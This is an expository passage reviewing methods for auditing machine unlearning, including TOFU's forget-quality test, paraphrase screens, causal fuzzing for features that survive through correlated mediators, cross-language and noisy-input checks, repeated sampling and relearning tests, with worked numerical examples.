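TOFU's own measure of forgetting has a different problem. For each question, it computes a truth ratio, which is the average length-adjusted probability of five wrong answers divided by that of a reworded right answer. It then compares the unlearned and retrained models' truth ratios with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between their cumulative distributions. Maini and colleagues call the test's p-value "forget quality" and read a high value as strong forgetting.

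This treats a failure to find a difference as evidence that there is none, a mistake that an equivalence test avoids. The p-value also depends on the number of questions. Forgetting 2 authors gives 40 questions, and the gap must be about 0.30 to be significant at the 5% level. Forgetting 20 authors gives 400 questions, and a gap of 0.10 is enough. A model with a gap of 0.2 would therefore count as having forgotten with 40 questions but not with 400.

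### Error rates on models whose state is known

Yang and Yeung checked how often the screen is wrong by running it on models they had built to be in a known state. They used paraphrases they had kept aside and scored only once. The screen rejected the original model, which retains all the facts, in all 45 test cases and accepted the retrained reference in 44. It accepted blends of the two models' weights more often the closer they were to the reference.

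The screen did much worse on suppression, which meant subtracting 10 from the original model's raw scores (logits) for the tokens in the forgotten answers. This makes the model very unlikely to produce those answers. The facts were still in the weights, but the screen accepted the model in 28 of the 45 cases. This follows from the screen's design, because it rejects a model only if the forgotten facts look too familiar, and suppression makes them look less familiar. In the other 17 cases, the penalty was presumably too small to raise the loss to the level of the controls.

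Another construction sent every question that named a forgotten subject to the base model and every other question to the original model. The screen rejected this construction in 35 cases. The shifts for the forgotten facts were exactly zero because the base model answered those questions. The original model answered the control questions, and its training on other facts had slightly changed its loss on them. The forgotten facts could therefore rank below the controls even though the answers to questions about them revealed nothing. A model that had really unlearned the facts could fail in the same way if unlearning returned their shifts to zero while the controls drifted. The reference failed only once, so such drift does not seem to be a problem for retrained models, but this is weaker evidence about other methods.

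Yang and Yeung also applied all the checks that need only questions and answers. One requires the loss on forgotten facts to be close to the retrained model's, which rules out models whose loss has risen too far. Together, the checks still accepted the suppressed model in 12 cases, because the penalty of 10 happened to put the loss at about the right level. An auditor without a retrained model cannot apply the loss requirement, so 28 in 45 is the more relevant error rate.

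Suppose 1,000 providers each submit a model to an auditor, and 300 of the models only suppress the facts while 700 have forgotten them. If the screen performs as it did in the 45 cases, it passes about 187 of the suppressing models and 684 of the others. About 21% of the models that pass then still hold the facts. If half of the models only suppress the facts, that share rises to 39%.

A rejection is more informative than a pass. In the first example, the screen rejects 113 suppressing models and 16 others, so about 88% of its rejections are correct.

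These percentages are illustrations, because the researchers chose the 45 cases rather than sampling at random from the models that providers would submit. The errors also clustered, since most of the suppressed models that passed every check came from the Qwen and OLMo families. Yang and Yeung report an upper confidence limit of 39.6% for the 12 cases but describe it as a summary of these models, not a prediction about others. A provider who used a different penalty would get a different pass rate, and real unlearning methods rarely remove the data's influence as cleanly as retraining does.

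### Grading other tests

Researchers have also graded other tests on models whose state was known. *Unlearning Evaluation through Subset Statistical Independence* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes one for classifiers. The test splits a group of images randomly into two halves and measures the statistical dependence between the network's activations on one half and on the other. Zhang, Li and colleagues reason that the network's responses to training images should be linked because those images shaped the same weights. The tester takes this measurement for the forget set, for images known to have been in training, and for images known not to have been. The forget set counts as forgotten if its result is more like that of the images not used in training.

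Zhang and colleagues tried this on retrained models, where they knew which images had been in training. They report F1 scores, which combine missed and false detections and where 1 is perfect. With 5% of CIFAR-10 left out of training, ResNet-18 scored 0.87 on groups of 400 images and 0.99 on groups of 2,000. A simpler network scored 0.69 and 0.81 on groups of the same sizes. With 20% left out, the simpler network scored only 0.45 on groups of 400, no better than guessing. The test therefore needs hundreds or thousands of forgotten images, and these scores do not show how it treats suppression.

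The explanation may also be wrong. The images in the two halves have no natural pairing, and the method shuffles one half 200 times, which would destroy any link between particular images. The signal could instead arise because training separated the activations into clearer clusters. If so, an unlearning method that only made those clusters less distinct could pass the test.

Dorna and colleagues used TOFU to grade 12 measures for language models. They trained 60 versions of a one-billion-parameter Llama model, half with the facts about the forgotten authors and half without. They varied the form of the training data to stop a measure from succeeding through superficial cues. Some models in the first group learned the facts from paraphrased answers or biographies. Some in the second group trained on wrong answers to the same questions, or on biographies of real celebrities.

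They define a measure's faithfulness as the probability that a random model from the first group scores higher than a random model from the second. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. They also stored an unlearned model's weights at 4-bit precision, which adds no information about the authors, and checked whether the apparent forgetting persisted. The table gives some of the results. A lower figure in the last column means the measured knowledge tended to rise after the change.

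| Measure | What it records | Faithfulness | Stability at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth ratio (adapted) | Preference for a right answer over a wrong one | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Membership inference (MinK) | Probability of the least likely words | 0.93 | 0.48 |
| Extraction strength | How little of the answer the model needs to complete the rest | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Exact memorization | Share of the answer's tokens that the model predicts correctly | 0.90 | 0.92 |
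| ROUGE | Word overlap with the right answer | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Paraphrased probability | Probability of a reworded right answer | 0.71 | 0.60 |

Extraction strength ranked best overall when Dorna and colleagues also scored how each measure behaved when a model was taught the facts again. ROUGE was mediocre, because a model's output can match much of an answer's wording without stating the fact in it.

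The faithfulness scores come from an easier test than Yang and Yeung's panel. The models in Dorna's first group had learned the facts, and nobody had tried to suppress that knowledge. They resemble the original model, which the paraphrase screen caught every time, rather than the suppressed model, which it usually missed. A faithfulness of 0.95 therefore doesn't show that the truth ratio can detect suppression. The 4-bit test comes closer to testing this, since it starts from unlearned models.

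An auditor also needs a cutoff for each measure. Dorna and colleagues chose the cutoff that best separated 30 models trained without the forgotten facts from 30 trained with them. The measure can be applied to a single model, but setting its cutoff this way required models trained without the facts, which the auditor was trying to avoid needing.

Dorna's ranking may not hold in other settings. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) graded 13 measures on a model that handles images and text. BLEU, another measure of word overlap, came first overall and a version of ROUGE came second, whereas ROUGE was eighth of 12 in Dorna's ranking. Min-K%++, a membership test, came last in both studies.

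Dorna and colleagues also compared eight unlearning methods, and their results show what can happen when an evaluation leaves out the retrained model. One ranking combined forgetting, general usefulness and privacy, where the privacy score measured how closely a method matched a retrained model under membership tests. GradDiff, which runs gradient ascent on the forget set while continuing to train on the retain set, came last with a score of 0.009, because it had forgotten far too much. When they dropped the privacy score, GradDiff came first with 0.87. By the same formula, the retrained model would score about 0.47, below six of the eight methods. (The paper prints 0.58, apparently carried over from the ranking with privacy.)

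## Influence that survives through correlated features

A deletion request may concern a feature of the inputs, such as which hospital a patient attended, instead of particular records or facts. Retraining without that feature may not be enough, because other features can carry the same information.

In Mazhar and Galhotra's hospital example, the provider deletes the hospital's name and identifier from the lung-disease model's inputs, which also include X-rays and clinical notes. But a patient's postcode, job history, insurance or referrals may still indicate where she goes for care. The X-ray may also indicate this, because hospitals use different contrast levels and grid settings on their scanners. A model that has learned to recognise Hospital A's scanner can keep giving that hospital's patients higher scores.

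In *CAFÉ*, Mazhar and Galhotra tested a small version of this case with 2,000 chest X-rays. They wrote a program that redraws the same anatomy in the style of either of two hospitals' scanners, and trained a network to predict infiltration, a lung abnormality. Switching the hospital changed the original model's score by 0.219. After they removed the hospital metadata, the switch still changed the score by 0.037 through the scanner style, though a test of the metadata alone gave zero. Training on both styles of each image reduced the effect to 0.013, and LEACE, a method that erases a concept from a network's internal representation, reduced it to 0.015.

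### Direct, indirect and total effects

The standard definitions come from Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*. Let z be the hospital (1 for Hospital A, 0 for another), m the scanner's contrast setting, and f(z, m) the model's score. Let m(1) be the setting that a patient's scan would have at Hospital A and m(0) the setting elsewhere. Then

total effect = f(1, m(1)) − f(0, m(0))

direct effect = f(1, m(0)) − f(0, m(0))

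indirect effect = f(0, m(1)) − f(0, m(0))

The total effect is how much the model's output changes when the hospital changes and the scanner setting changes with it. The direct effect is the change when only the hospital's name changes and the scanner setting stays the same. The indirect effect is the change when the name stays the same and only the scanner setting changes. Features that pass the influence on, such as the scanner setting, are called mediators.

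Suppose the score is 0.10z + 0.04m, where z is 1 for Hospital A and 0 elsewhere, and m is the contrast setting, which is 5 at Hospital A and 3 elsewhere. The hospital's direct effect on the score is 0.10, its indirect effect through m is 0.08, and the total is 0.18. If the provider deletes z, changing the hospital's name no longer changes the score, so the direct effect is zero, but the indirect effect of 0.08 remains. If the contrast setting reliably identifies the hospital, retraining can raise the setting's weight from 0.04 to 0.09, which increases the indirect effect to 0.18, as large as the original total.

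Pearl describes the same situation in hiring. If the law forbids employers to ask about gender, and they have no other way to know it, any remaining preference must come from gender's indirect effect, for instance through qualifications.

The direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect only in linear models. If a model adds 0.10 only when the hospital is A and the contrast is high, and other hospitals use low contrast, the direct and indirect effects are both zero but the total is 0.10. A tester who measures only the direct and indirect effects can therefore miss the influence.

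Some recent unlearning methods deal only with a feature's direct effect. *Unlearning to Protect* (2026), a paper on the security of connected devices, sets the unwanted feature's weight in the network's first layer to zero and treats its influence as removed. In *Feature Unlearning*, Yang et al. (2025) shuffle the feature's values across the training data and fine-tune the model on the result. They count it as a success that the remaining features keep their information. If one of those features is the scanner setting, the hospital still affects the score through it.

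A correlated feature does not always reveal the removed one, however. *LEGO* (2025) removed users' occupations from a film recommender. An attacker could still guess gender, which is correlated with occupation, almost as well as before. Balanced accuracy (average accuracy over the groups) fell only from 71.3% to 70.7% for gender, but from 11.4% to 4.7% for occupation. An auditor therefore has to measure whether a correlated feature preserves the removed feature's influence.

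### Causal fuzzing

Fuzzing tests software by feeding a program many altered inputs and watching for failures. Mazhar and Galhotra propose causal fuzzing, in which the tester alters the target feature along with whatever depends on it. For a heart-disease model that should have forgotten whether patients smoke, the steps are as follows.

1. The tester draws a causal graph, a map of which features influence which, from knowledge of the subject or with an algorithm that infers such maps from data. From this graph the tester picks a few likely mediators, such as blood pressure and body mass index (BMI).
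2. The tester changes the target and updates the mediators. Suppose a smoker's blood pressure is 135, and a formula fitted to patient data predicts 130 for smokers like her and 122 for non-smokers. The 5 points by which she exceeds the prediction are presumably particular to her, so her altered record has a blood pressure of 127.
3. The tester gives the model the original and altered records and notes the change in its score. Repeating this for many patients and averaging the absolute changes gives an estimate of the total effect.
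4. To find out where the influence travels, the tester repeats the comparison while updating one mediator at a time and holding the others fixed.
5. The tester ranks the paths by the size of their effects, so that the report might begin with "smoking → blood pressure → prediction". If the total exceeds a tolerance set in advance, the model fails.

The query budget limits how many effects the tester can measure and for how many patients. Each comparison takes two queries, so measuring the total effect, the direct effect and three paths takes ten queries per patient. With 1,000 queries, the tester could make all five comparisons for 100 patients or measure only the total effect for 500. Categorical mediators need more queries, because in *CAFÉ* the tester averages over several values that the mediator might have taken.

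### Three demonstrations

Mazhar and Galhotra tested the method on three datasets: Adult Income, from census records; Drug Consumption, a survey that includes personality scores; and a partly synthetic set on heart disease. They unlearned the target feature by retraining the model without it. They compared causal fuzzing with SHAP, group fairness metrics, and permutation importance, which shuffles a feature's values and measures how much worse the model performs.

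With smoking removed from the heart-disease model, SHAP and permutation importance suggested that its influence was negligible, but causal fuzzing detected substantial influence through blood pressure and BMI. In the drug survey, education seemed to matter little overall, but it acted through two strong paths in opposite directions. In the income data, age had a moderate influence overall and a dominant one among people under 40. With BMI removed from the heart-disease model, its remaining influence through blood pressure was much stronger in older patients.

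The paper gives few numbers for these results, so a reader cannot tell how large "substantial" is. The comparison in the smoking case is also one-sided, because SHAP and permutation importance measure how a model responds to a particular input, and a model retrained without that input cannot respond to it. Both measures would therefore show no influence from smoking, however much of it passed through blood pressure.

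*CAFÉ* reports the missing numbers and includes stronger competing checks. Mazhar and Galhotra used two standard artificial networks of variables with known causal relations, Insurance and ALARM. For each network, they audited 15 models retrained without the target feature and 15 clean models that used neither the target nor anything it influences. The retrained models kept 84% of the target's original influence in the Insurance tests and 93% in the ALARM tests. The table shows how often each check flagged a model.

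| Check | Retrained models flagged (Insurance / ALARM) | Clean models flagged (Insurance / ALARM) |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, permutation importance and similar checks | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Backdoor adjustment: average effect estimated from observed data and the same causal graph | 47% / 0% | 0% / 7% |
| Statistical parity: difference in positive predictions between groups | 27% / 0% | 40% / 0% |
| Attribute inference: guessing the target from the outputs | 13% / 7% | 33% / 13% |
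| CAFÉ | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% |

CAFÉ's perfect results are partly due to how the test was set up. Its tolerance here was zero, so any detectable response counted as a failure. With a correct graph, a clean model receives the same relevant inputs before and after the change, so its score cannot move. Ranking features by their remaining influence was harder. CAFÉ ordered 92–93% of pairs correctly on average, compared with 71% for the best existing check and 50% for guessing.

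On the real Adult data, Mazhar and Galhotra estimate that 32% of education's influence on predicted income survived retraining without education. Also removing occupation, education's strongest proxy, lowered this only to 27%. For sex the figure was 94%, because another column records whether a person is a husband or a wife. That column nearly duplicates sex, so the provider should have noticed it without a causal test. The percentages also depend on an assumed order of causes, and they can't be checked against the true effects, which are unknown for real data.

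### Effects that cancel or affect only some people

The education result is an example of cancellation. According to Mazhar and Galhotra, more education lowered the model's estimate of drug risk through conscientiousness and health awareness, and raised it through extraversion and social exposure.

Suppose the first path changes the score by −0.10 and the second by +0.10. The total is zero, so the model passes a test of the total effect. This result is correct for the people tested, since changing their education would not change their scores. If the provider then uses the model in a country where education affects social life half as much, the second path contributes +0.05 and the total becomes −0.05. The model hasn't changed, but it now gives lower scores to people with more education.

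Averaging absolute changes stops one person's rise from offsetting another's fall, but two opposing effects can still cancel within each person. In one artificial case in *CAFÉ*, two paths had effects of +0.53 and −0.50 after retraining. If the total effect were exactly their sum, 0.03, the model would pass at a tolerance of 0.05. If the second path then lost half its strength, the total would rise to 0.28. Mazhar and Galhotra base the verdict on the total alone and use the separate paths for diagnosis, but they suggest also examining the paths when a model passes narrowly.

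Further training can also expose a hidden difference between models that give the same output. Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026) prove this for deleted records in *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?* For example, two models might each multiply an internal feature by a weight. One has a feature of 1 and a weight of 2, and the other has a feature of 2 and a weight of 1, so both return 2. A training step changes each weight in proportion to its feature. With a step size of 0.1 and a gradient of 1 with respect to the output, the weights become 1.9 and 0.8, so the same training step leaves the models returning 1.9 and 1.6.

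Dolgova and colleagues tested image classifiers after deleting 20% of the training data. They froze each network's internal features and trained a new final layer to recognise flowers. Features from the model retrained without the deleted data gave 90.3% accuracy, while those from eight unlearning methods gave between 75.5% and 89.7%. Accuracy was generally lower when the unlearned model lacked more of the retrained model's features. The experiment concerns deleted images, so it doesn't measure reliance on a removed attribute, but it gives some reason to repeat an audit after any further training.

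An average can also hide strong influence in a small group. In another artificial case in *CAFÉ*, the remaining influence was 0.076 over the whole population and 0.39 in a group that made up a tenth of it. Unlearning can move influence from one group to another. Mazhar and Galhotra found that FOUL, a method that makes small corrections to a model's weights, reduced the average influence over the population by 30% but raised the influence in one group from 0.07 to 0.28.

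Checking subgroups needs no new queries, because the tester already has a result for each person. But a tester who searches many groups will probably find a few with large effects by chance, especially if the groups are small. Mazhar and Galhotra therefore have the tester declare the groups in advance.

### A missed leak or a different demand

In the three demonstrations, Mazhar and Galhotra had retrained the supposedly faulty models without the target feature. Under the retraining standard, such a model is the reference, so it cannot fail. In *CAFÉ*, they accept that their criterion differs from matching a retrained model and is stronger when the request covers influence through other features. This leaves open whether their test finds leaks that the retraining standard misses or imposes a requirement that was not in the deletion request.

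High blood pressure contributes to heart disease whatever its cause, so a good model of heart disease risk should use it. Suppose the original model adds 0.002 to its risk score for each point of blood pressure and 0.10 for smoking, and that smoking raises blood pressure by 10 points. Smoking then raises the score by 0.12 in total, 0.10 directly and 0.02 through blood pressure. After retraining without the smoking column, the weight on blood pressure might rise to 0.003, because high blood pressure now also serves as a sign that the patient smokes. Smoking would then still raise the score by 0.03 through blood pressure.

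Of that 0.03, 0.02 was there before unlearning because blood pressure matters in itself. The other 0.01 comes from blood pressure standing in for the deleted smoking column. The full 0.03 is allowed under the retraining standard but counts as a failure under the causal test. A regulator who wanted smoking forgotten would probably object only to the 0.01, and to isolate it, an auditor would have to compare the weight on blood pressure before and after unlearning.

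The scanner is different, because its contrast setting has no medical meaning. Anything the setting adds to a patient's predicted risk is the bias that the regulator ordered the provider to remove. Here the causal test detects a real leak that retraining does not remove.

Fairness research already has a way to express this difference. In *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, Chiappa and Gillam (2018) discuss graduate admissions at Berkeley, which rejected women more often than men because women applied more often to departments that admitted few people. They consider it fair for gender to influence admission through the choice of department. By their definition, a decision is fair to a person if it would have been the same had her gender differed only along the unfair paths.

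*What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2022) explains that if every path counts as unfair, this becomes counterfactual fairness, an older and stricter criterion. The decision must be the same as it would have been if the person's gender, with all its consequences, had been different. Mazhar and Galhotra require essentially the same of a forgotten feature, since they prohibit every causal path from it, though they distinguish their work from fairness research by its purpose, which is to test a finished model.

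The law may not require removing influence that passes through correlated features. Pearl quotes an American court ruling on employment discrimination in which the test is whether the employer would have acted the same had the employee been of a different race and everything else been the same. This test covers only the direct effect of race, so a model retrained without the race column would pass.

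A deletion request for a feature should therefore state which paths it covers. A regulator could prohibit any influence of the hospital through the scanner but allow influence through the treatment a patient received there. The path-by-path results of causal fuzzing would help check compliance with such an order, even though the test's verdict doesn't depend on which path the influence takes.

The strict demand is also hard to meet by correcting the mediators, which is how Chiappa and Gillam remove unfair influence. For a smoker, the system would subtract the 10 points that smoking adds to her blood pressure and predict from the lower figure. But to do this it has to know that she smokes, which is the information the provider was told to remove. Ignoring blood pressure would avoid this problem but make the model worse for everyone. The correction would also underestimate the smoker's risk,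 since the extra pressure strains her heart whatever caused it.

The causal test can also be too weak. It passes a model that relies on the postcode, because changing the hospital would not change the patient's address. In a *CAFÉ* experiment where hospital and scanner style were related only through a common cause, the test correctly found no effect of the hospital. But a simple classifier could identify the hospital from the network's internal features (AUROC 0.72, where 0.5 is guessing). This leak is acceptable if the aim is to stop the hospital from changing predictions, but not if the aim is to keep the hospital secret. The independence condition would detect reliance on the postcode, but it also rejects models that the hospital does not influence.

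### When the causal graph is wrong

All these results depend on a causal graph that somebody has to draw. If the graph omits an arrow from the target to a mediator, the tester doesn't update that mediator and may miss a leak. Mazhar and Galhotra removed the arrow to the target's most influential mediator and still caught every faulty model, but only because other paths carried some of the influence.

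Adding a false arrow has the opposite effect. When they drew one from the target to a feature that the clean models used, the test flagged 93% of those models on Insurance and 80% on ALARM. They call this failing safe and advise testers to include doubtful arrows, but it means a provider who has done the work properly can be falsely accused. In their experiments, a statistical check of the suspect arrow rejected every false one and only 3% of the true ones, so a tester could withdraw most such alarms. However, the check cannot detect an arrow that points the wrong way, and the test's result for the postcode depends on the arrow's direction.

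Even with a correct graph, observed data may not be enough to determine an effect. *PC-Fairness* (2019) gives examples of total and path-specific effects for which researchers can calculate only a range of possible values. Unlike someone who studies admissions or hiring, an auditor of a model can get the model's prediction on any input, so only the effect of the target on the mediators has to come from observed data. Where several graphs are plausible, an auditor could run the test with each and report the range of results. Mazhar and Galhotra suggest testing families of graphs and reporting levels of assurance instead of a single verdict, but they leave this for future work.

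### Unrealistic inputs and text

Changing one feature can make a record unrealistic. If a tester changes "male" to "female" in a census record but leaves "husband" in the relationship column, the training data probably contains almost nothing like the new record, and the model's prediction may be arbitrary. Updating the features that depend on sex makes the record more realistic, but the formulas for those updates may be poor, especially for combinations that are rare in the data.

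In *CAFÉ*, Mazhar and Galhotra found that using straight-line formulas for curved relationships made the errors in the estimated effects four to five times as large as with a more flexible method. The test still ranked the models correctly in 29 of 30 comparisons. A rough formula may therefore be good enough for choosing between two unlearned models, but not for deciding whether one model's influence is below a tolerance of, say, 0.05.

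Images and text are harder, because the target may not have a column. *Don't Forget Too Much* (2024) gives the example of a gender classifier that has to forget skin colour, although its training data has no labels for it. In the X-ray experiment, Mazhar and Galhotra could change the hospital only because they had written the program that imitated its scanner.

Nobody has an equivalent for clinical notes. To rewrite a note as if the patient had gone to another hospital, a tester would have to decide what to change. The letterhead and the doctors' names would change, but the abbreviations, the order of the findings and the choice of treatment might change too. Two testers could reasonably edit the same note differently and reach different verdicts. Mazhar and Galhotra consider how to define mediators in text an open problem, partly because a mediator should remain recognisable when someone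 rewords the passage.

Rewording alone can change a language model's answers. If a tester edits the note to change the hospital and the predicted risk moves by 0.04, the cause may be the new hospital or only the new wording. To help estimate the effect of wording, the tester could also reword the note without changing the hospital and see how much the prediction moves. If it typically moves by 0.03, most of the 0.04 may have nothing to do with the hospital. The tester still has to decide which parts of the note depend on the hospital.

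## What limited questions and limited access leave unseen

Testers who reword a question usually still ask it in one language and record one answer. The same model may fail the test when it is asked in another language, shown a photograph with faint noise added, or asked the same question a thousand times. Outputs also reflect only part of what happens inside a network, so a tester who can read the internal activations may find differences that no question would reveal.

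### The same facts in another language

Translating a question changes every word but keeps the meaning, so it tests more than rewording does. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026) used a version of TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors, in English, Spanish, Italian, Hindi and Chinese, with Hindi and Chinese also written in Latin letters. Bilingual reviewers judged that 93% to 99% of the translations they sampled preserved the facts.

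The researchers made a model forget 20 of the 200 authors in one language, then tested it in the other languages. Their method, UNLEARN, finds a component of the weights that encodes the targeted facts and subtracts it. Of the seven methods they compared, only UNLEARN passed TOFU's own test in English on all three models.

The researchers counted a p-value above 0.1 on that test as forgetting. The p-values range from about 10⁻¹⁷ to 0.3 and are hard to compare, so the table converts the Llama 3 results into the gap that the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures between the tested model and a retrained one. The conversion assumes the test used all 400 forgotten questions, in which case a gap below about 0.087 passes.

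| Language of the questions | Before unlearning | After unlearning in English | After unlearning in Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.29 | 0.07, passes | 0.13, fails |
| Spanish | 0.27 | 0.08, passes | 0.16, fails |
| Italian | 0.31 | 0.07, passes | 0.19, fails |
| Hindi, own script | 0.31 | 0.10, fails | 0.08, passes |
| Hindi, Latin letters | 0.26 | 0.08, passes | 0.09, fails |

Unlearning in English carried over to every other language and script tested except Hindi in its own script, where the model narrowly failed. Unlearning in Hindi carried over much less, and more than half of the original gap remained on Italian questions. An auditor who tested each model only in the language used for unlearning would have passed both.

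Lizzo and Heck's results don't fully support their conclusion that the information is still accessible through other languages. A model that fails the test differs from a retrained one, but the difference may come from damage rather than memory. Unlearning in English barely changed the model's general usefulness in English (from 0.62 to 0.60 on TOFU's scale) but lowered it in Hindi from 0.41 to 0.28, so the model may have failed in Hindi partly because its Hindi got worse. Another model, Mixtral, scored only 0.05 in Chinese before any unlearning, so its failures in Chinese are weak evidence that it remembers the data. Counting how many forgotten facts the model states correctly in each language would test their conclusion more directly.

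Some evidence suggests a cause inside the model. When the researchers removed the component of the weights that the languages shared, the model forgot the facts in every language. Removing a component specific to one language mainly affected that language. All these results come from one unlearning method tested on invented facts, so forgetting may carry over between languages better or worse with other methods.

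### Slightly altered photographs

For an image classifier, the nearest thing to a paraphrase is the same photograph with a little noise added. Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2025), in *The Unseen Threat*, ask whether an unlearned model recognises such copies more often than a retrained model does. For a forgotten photograph with label y, they define residual knowledge as

r = Pr[unlearned model gives a noisy copy the label y] / Pr[retrained model gives a noisy copy the label y]

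They estimate both probabilities from 100 noisy copies of the photograph. If the unlearned model labels 96 copies correctly and the retrained model labels 80 correctly, r is 96/80, or 1.2. A value above 1 suggests that the unlearned model still retains information about the photograph, and a value well below 1 suggests that unlearning went too far.

On CIFAR-10, with half of one class as the forget set and noise of about 0.03, more than 7% of the forgotten photographs showed residual knowledge. Fine-tuning on the retain set left the ratio about as high as in the original model. On a smaller dataset, a method that approximates the network with a linear model scored close to a retrained model on the usual measures, but its ratio stayed above 1. Gradient ascent had a ratio below 1 even without noise.

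These ratios have no baseline for how much retrained models differ from one another. Hsu and colleagues give the retrained model a ratio of exactly 1, but only because they compare it with itself. A second retrained model would differ from the first, and averaging the ratios would tend to push its result above 1. Suppose one retrained model recognises 100 noisy copies of photograph A and 50 of photograph B, and another recognises 50 and 100. The ratios are 2 and 0.5, and their average is 1.25 whichever model is the numerator. A ratio slightly above 1 is therefore weak evidence of incomplete forgetting, although the ratios are still useful for comparing unlearning methods.

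The paper also calls disagreement between unlearned and retrained models "inevitable" in high dimensions. It treats each input as a point on a sphere and assumes that the two models disagree on at least half of the surface. If that half were the southern hemisphere of an ordinary globe, the hemisphere and all points within 0.05 radii of it would cover about 52.5% of the surface. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and on a sphere with that many dimensions, a hemisphere and the same margin cover more than 99% of the surface. Almost every photograph would then be only a tiny change away from an input on which the models disagree.

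"Inevitable" is too strong for the theorem. Nobody has shown that two well-trained classifiers disagree on half of all possible inputs. The guaranteed probability of disagreement also contains the factor 2δ/(1 − e^(−ε)), where ε and δ are the limits in certified unlearning. If ε is 1 and δ is 0.00001, that probability is only about 3 in 100,000, and if δ is 0, it is 0. The disagreements covered by the theorem also include cases in which the retrained model recognises the altered photograph and the unlearned one doesn't. The case for testing noisy copies therefore depends on the experiments.

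### One answer or a thousand

Language models usually pick their words at random according to probabilities, so one answer is only a sample. If a model gives a deleted phone number in 1% of its answers, a tester has a 1% chance of seeing it by asking once and a 95% chance by asking 300 times. A tester who always takes the most likely answer may never see it.

*On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning* measures the effect of repeated sampling on a task small enough to list every possible answer. A model generates all 256 combinations of 16 colours and 16 shapes equally often. After retraining without "red circle", the model should almost never generate that pair, while each of the others appears about once in 255 samples. A pair's absence from a few dozen samples therefore doesn't show that the model has forgotten it. In 1,020 samples, a pair that the model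 retains has a 1.8% chance of never appearing.

With 1,020 samples per test, counting colour-shape pairs reliably identified all 256 deletions, while counting colours and shapes separately in the same samples identified none. Deleting "red circle" lowers the expected number of red answers only from about 64 to 60, well within chance variation, but it lowers the number of red circles from 4 to 0. A tester can therefore collect enough answers and still miss a deletion by summarising them badly.

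The researchers also used this task to ask whether an unlearning method that can forget one pair can forget any pair. They required a test to detect the requested deletion at least 90% of the time and to raise a false alarm at most 5% of the time after any other deletion. Retraining met this standard for every pair. The best of the 18 approximate methods and variants they compared met it for 98% of requests with 16 pairs, 29% with 64, and 17% with 256. Some methods hardly lowered the probability of the requested pair. Gradient ascent eliminated it but disturbed the other pairs so much that the test flagged them as deleted too.

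Longer training helped, with five of 28 configurations handling all 256 requests after 800 steps instead of 80, but retraining itself took only 800 steps. A provider's report of one successful deletion is therefore little evidence about the next request, at least for methods that need much less computation than retraining.

### Teaching the model again

A relearning test looks for knowledge that a model holds but doesn't express. The tester trains the unlearned model briefly and measures how much of the forgotten knowledge returns, or how quickly. If the weights still hold most of it, a little training should be enough to bring it back. (The round-trip test also teaches the facts again, but it uses the result to measure damage to other knowledge.)

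Hsu and colleagues measured how quickly models relearned the forgotten photographs by training each model on them until its error was within 5% of the original model's. On CIFAR-10, the retrained model needed about 17 passes through the data. A model unlearned with NegGrad+, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set, needed one pass. NegGrad+ had been among the methods closest to retraining on accuracy and membership tests, so those tests had mostly missed this difference.

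The number of passes means little without the retrained model as a control. On the smaller dataset, where the forget set was only 100 photographs, the retrained model reached the same standard in 3.3 passes. An unlearned model that recovered in three passes would look ordinary there but suspicious on the larger dataset. Recovery can also be too slow. A model unlearned with SCRUB had not recovered after 30 passes on CIFAR-10, so it was harder to teach than a model that had never seen the photographs. These figures are averages of three runs, and the standard deviation for one method was 15 passes, so small differences in speed are not informative.

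For facts in a language model, a tester can express the result as a recovery score:

recovery = (u − c) / (o − c)

The score is (u − c)/(o − c), where u is the unlearned model's accuracy on the forgotten facts after the brief training, c is the accuracy after the same training of a control model that never knew the facts, and o is the original model's accuracy. Suppose the original model answers 90% of the questions correctly, and the training raises the unlearned model from 30% to 75% and the control from 25% to 40%. The control gained 15 points with nothing to recover, so some of the unlearned model's 45-point gain may also be new learning. The score is then (75 − 40)/(90 − 40), or 0.7. If the control had also reached 75%, the score would be 0, because the training would have taught the facts from scratch.

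In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) fine-tuned unlearned models on some of the forgotten facts, then tested them on others that could not be guessed from the first group. This made it less likely that the models were learning the tested facts anew. For facts learned in original training, the fine-tuning recovered 88% of the accuracy the models had before unlearning. Deeb and Roger also warned that unlearning may look more robust when the facts were learned in a later round of fine-tuning. If so, TOFU and other tests that use invented facts may overstate how well unlearning works.

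A tester still needs a control when the test facts are separate from the training facts, because practice with the questions can also raise the score. This may have happened when Phi-1.5 was trained on TOFU questions. Where no retrained model exists, the tester could ask the same model about similar facts it never learned, before and after the training. If accuracy rises by 45 points on the forgotten facts and by 15 on the never-learned ones, the extra 30 points probably come from knowledge that remained in the weights.

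A high recovery score contradicts the claim that the information is gone, but a low one covers only the training that the tester tried.

### Deletions that the outputs do not show

Outputs can also fail to show a real deletion. *On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning* examines this with 502 retrained image classifiers for pet breeds and aircraft. The researchers retrained a model without one chosen photograph at a time, so they knew each deletion was real. They then used a membership test to check whether the deletion was visible in the models' responses.

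The pet classifier represents each photograph as 512 numbers, and its final layer converts these into scores for 37 breeds. The predicted probabilities depend only on the differences between the scores, so they can reflect at most 36 independent combinations of the 512 numbers. The researchers first tested only these 36 combinations, then widened the test in steps to all 512 numbers. At each step, they compared the model retrained without a photograph to models that had kept it, and accepted false alarms on at most 5% of the latter.

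The test missed many deletions in the narrow view. For 7.8% of the photographs, it detected the deletion only in the wider view. At every width, it detected the deletion of a photograph of a Great Pyrenees but missed that of an American bulldog. For an English cocker spaniel, it found no difference with the 36 combinations but a clear one with 256. With 384 or more, the difference remained, but the false alarms exceeded the limit.

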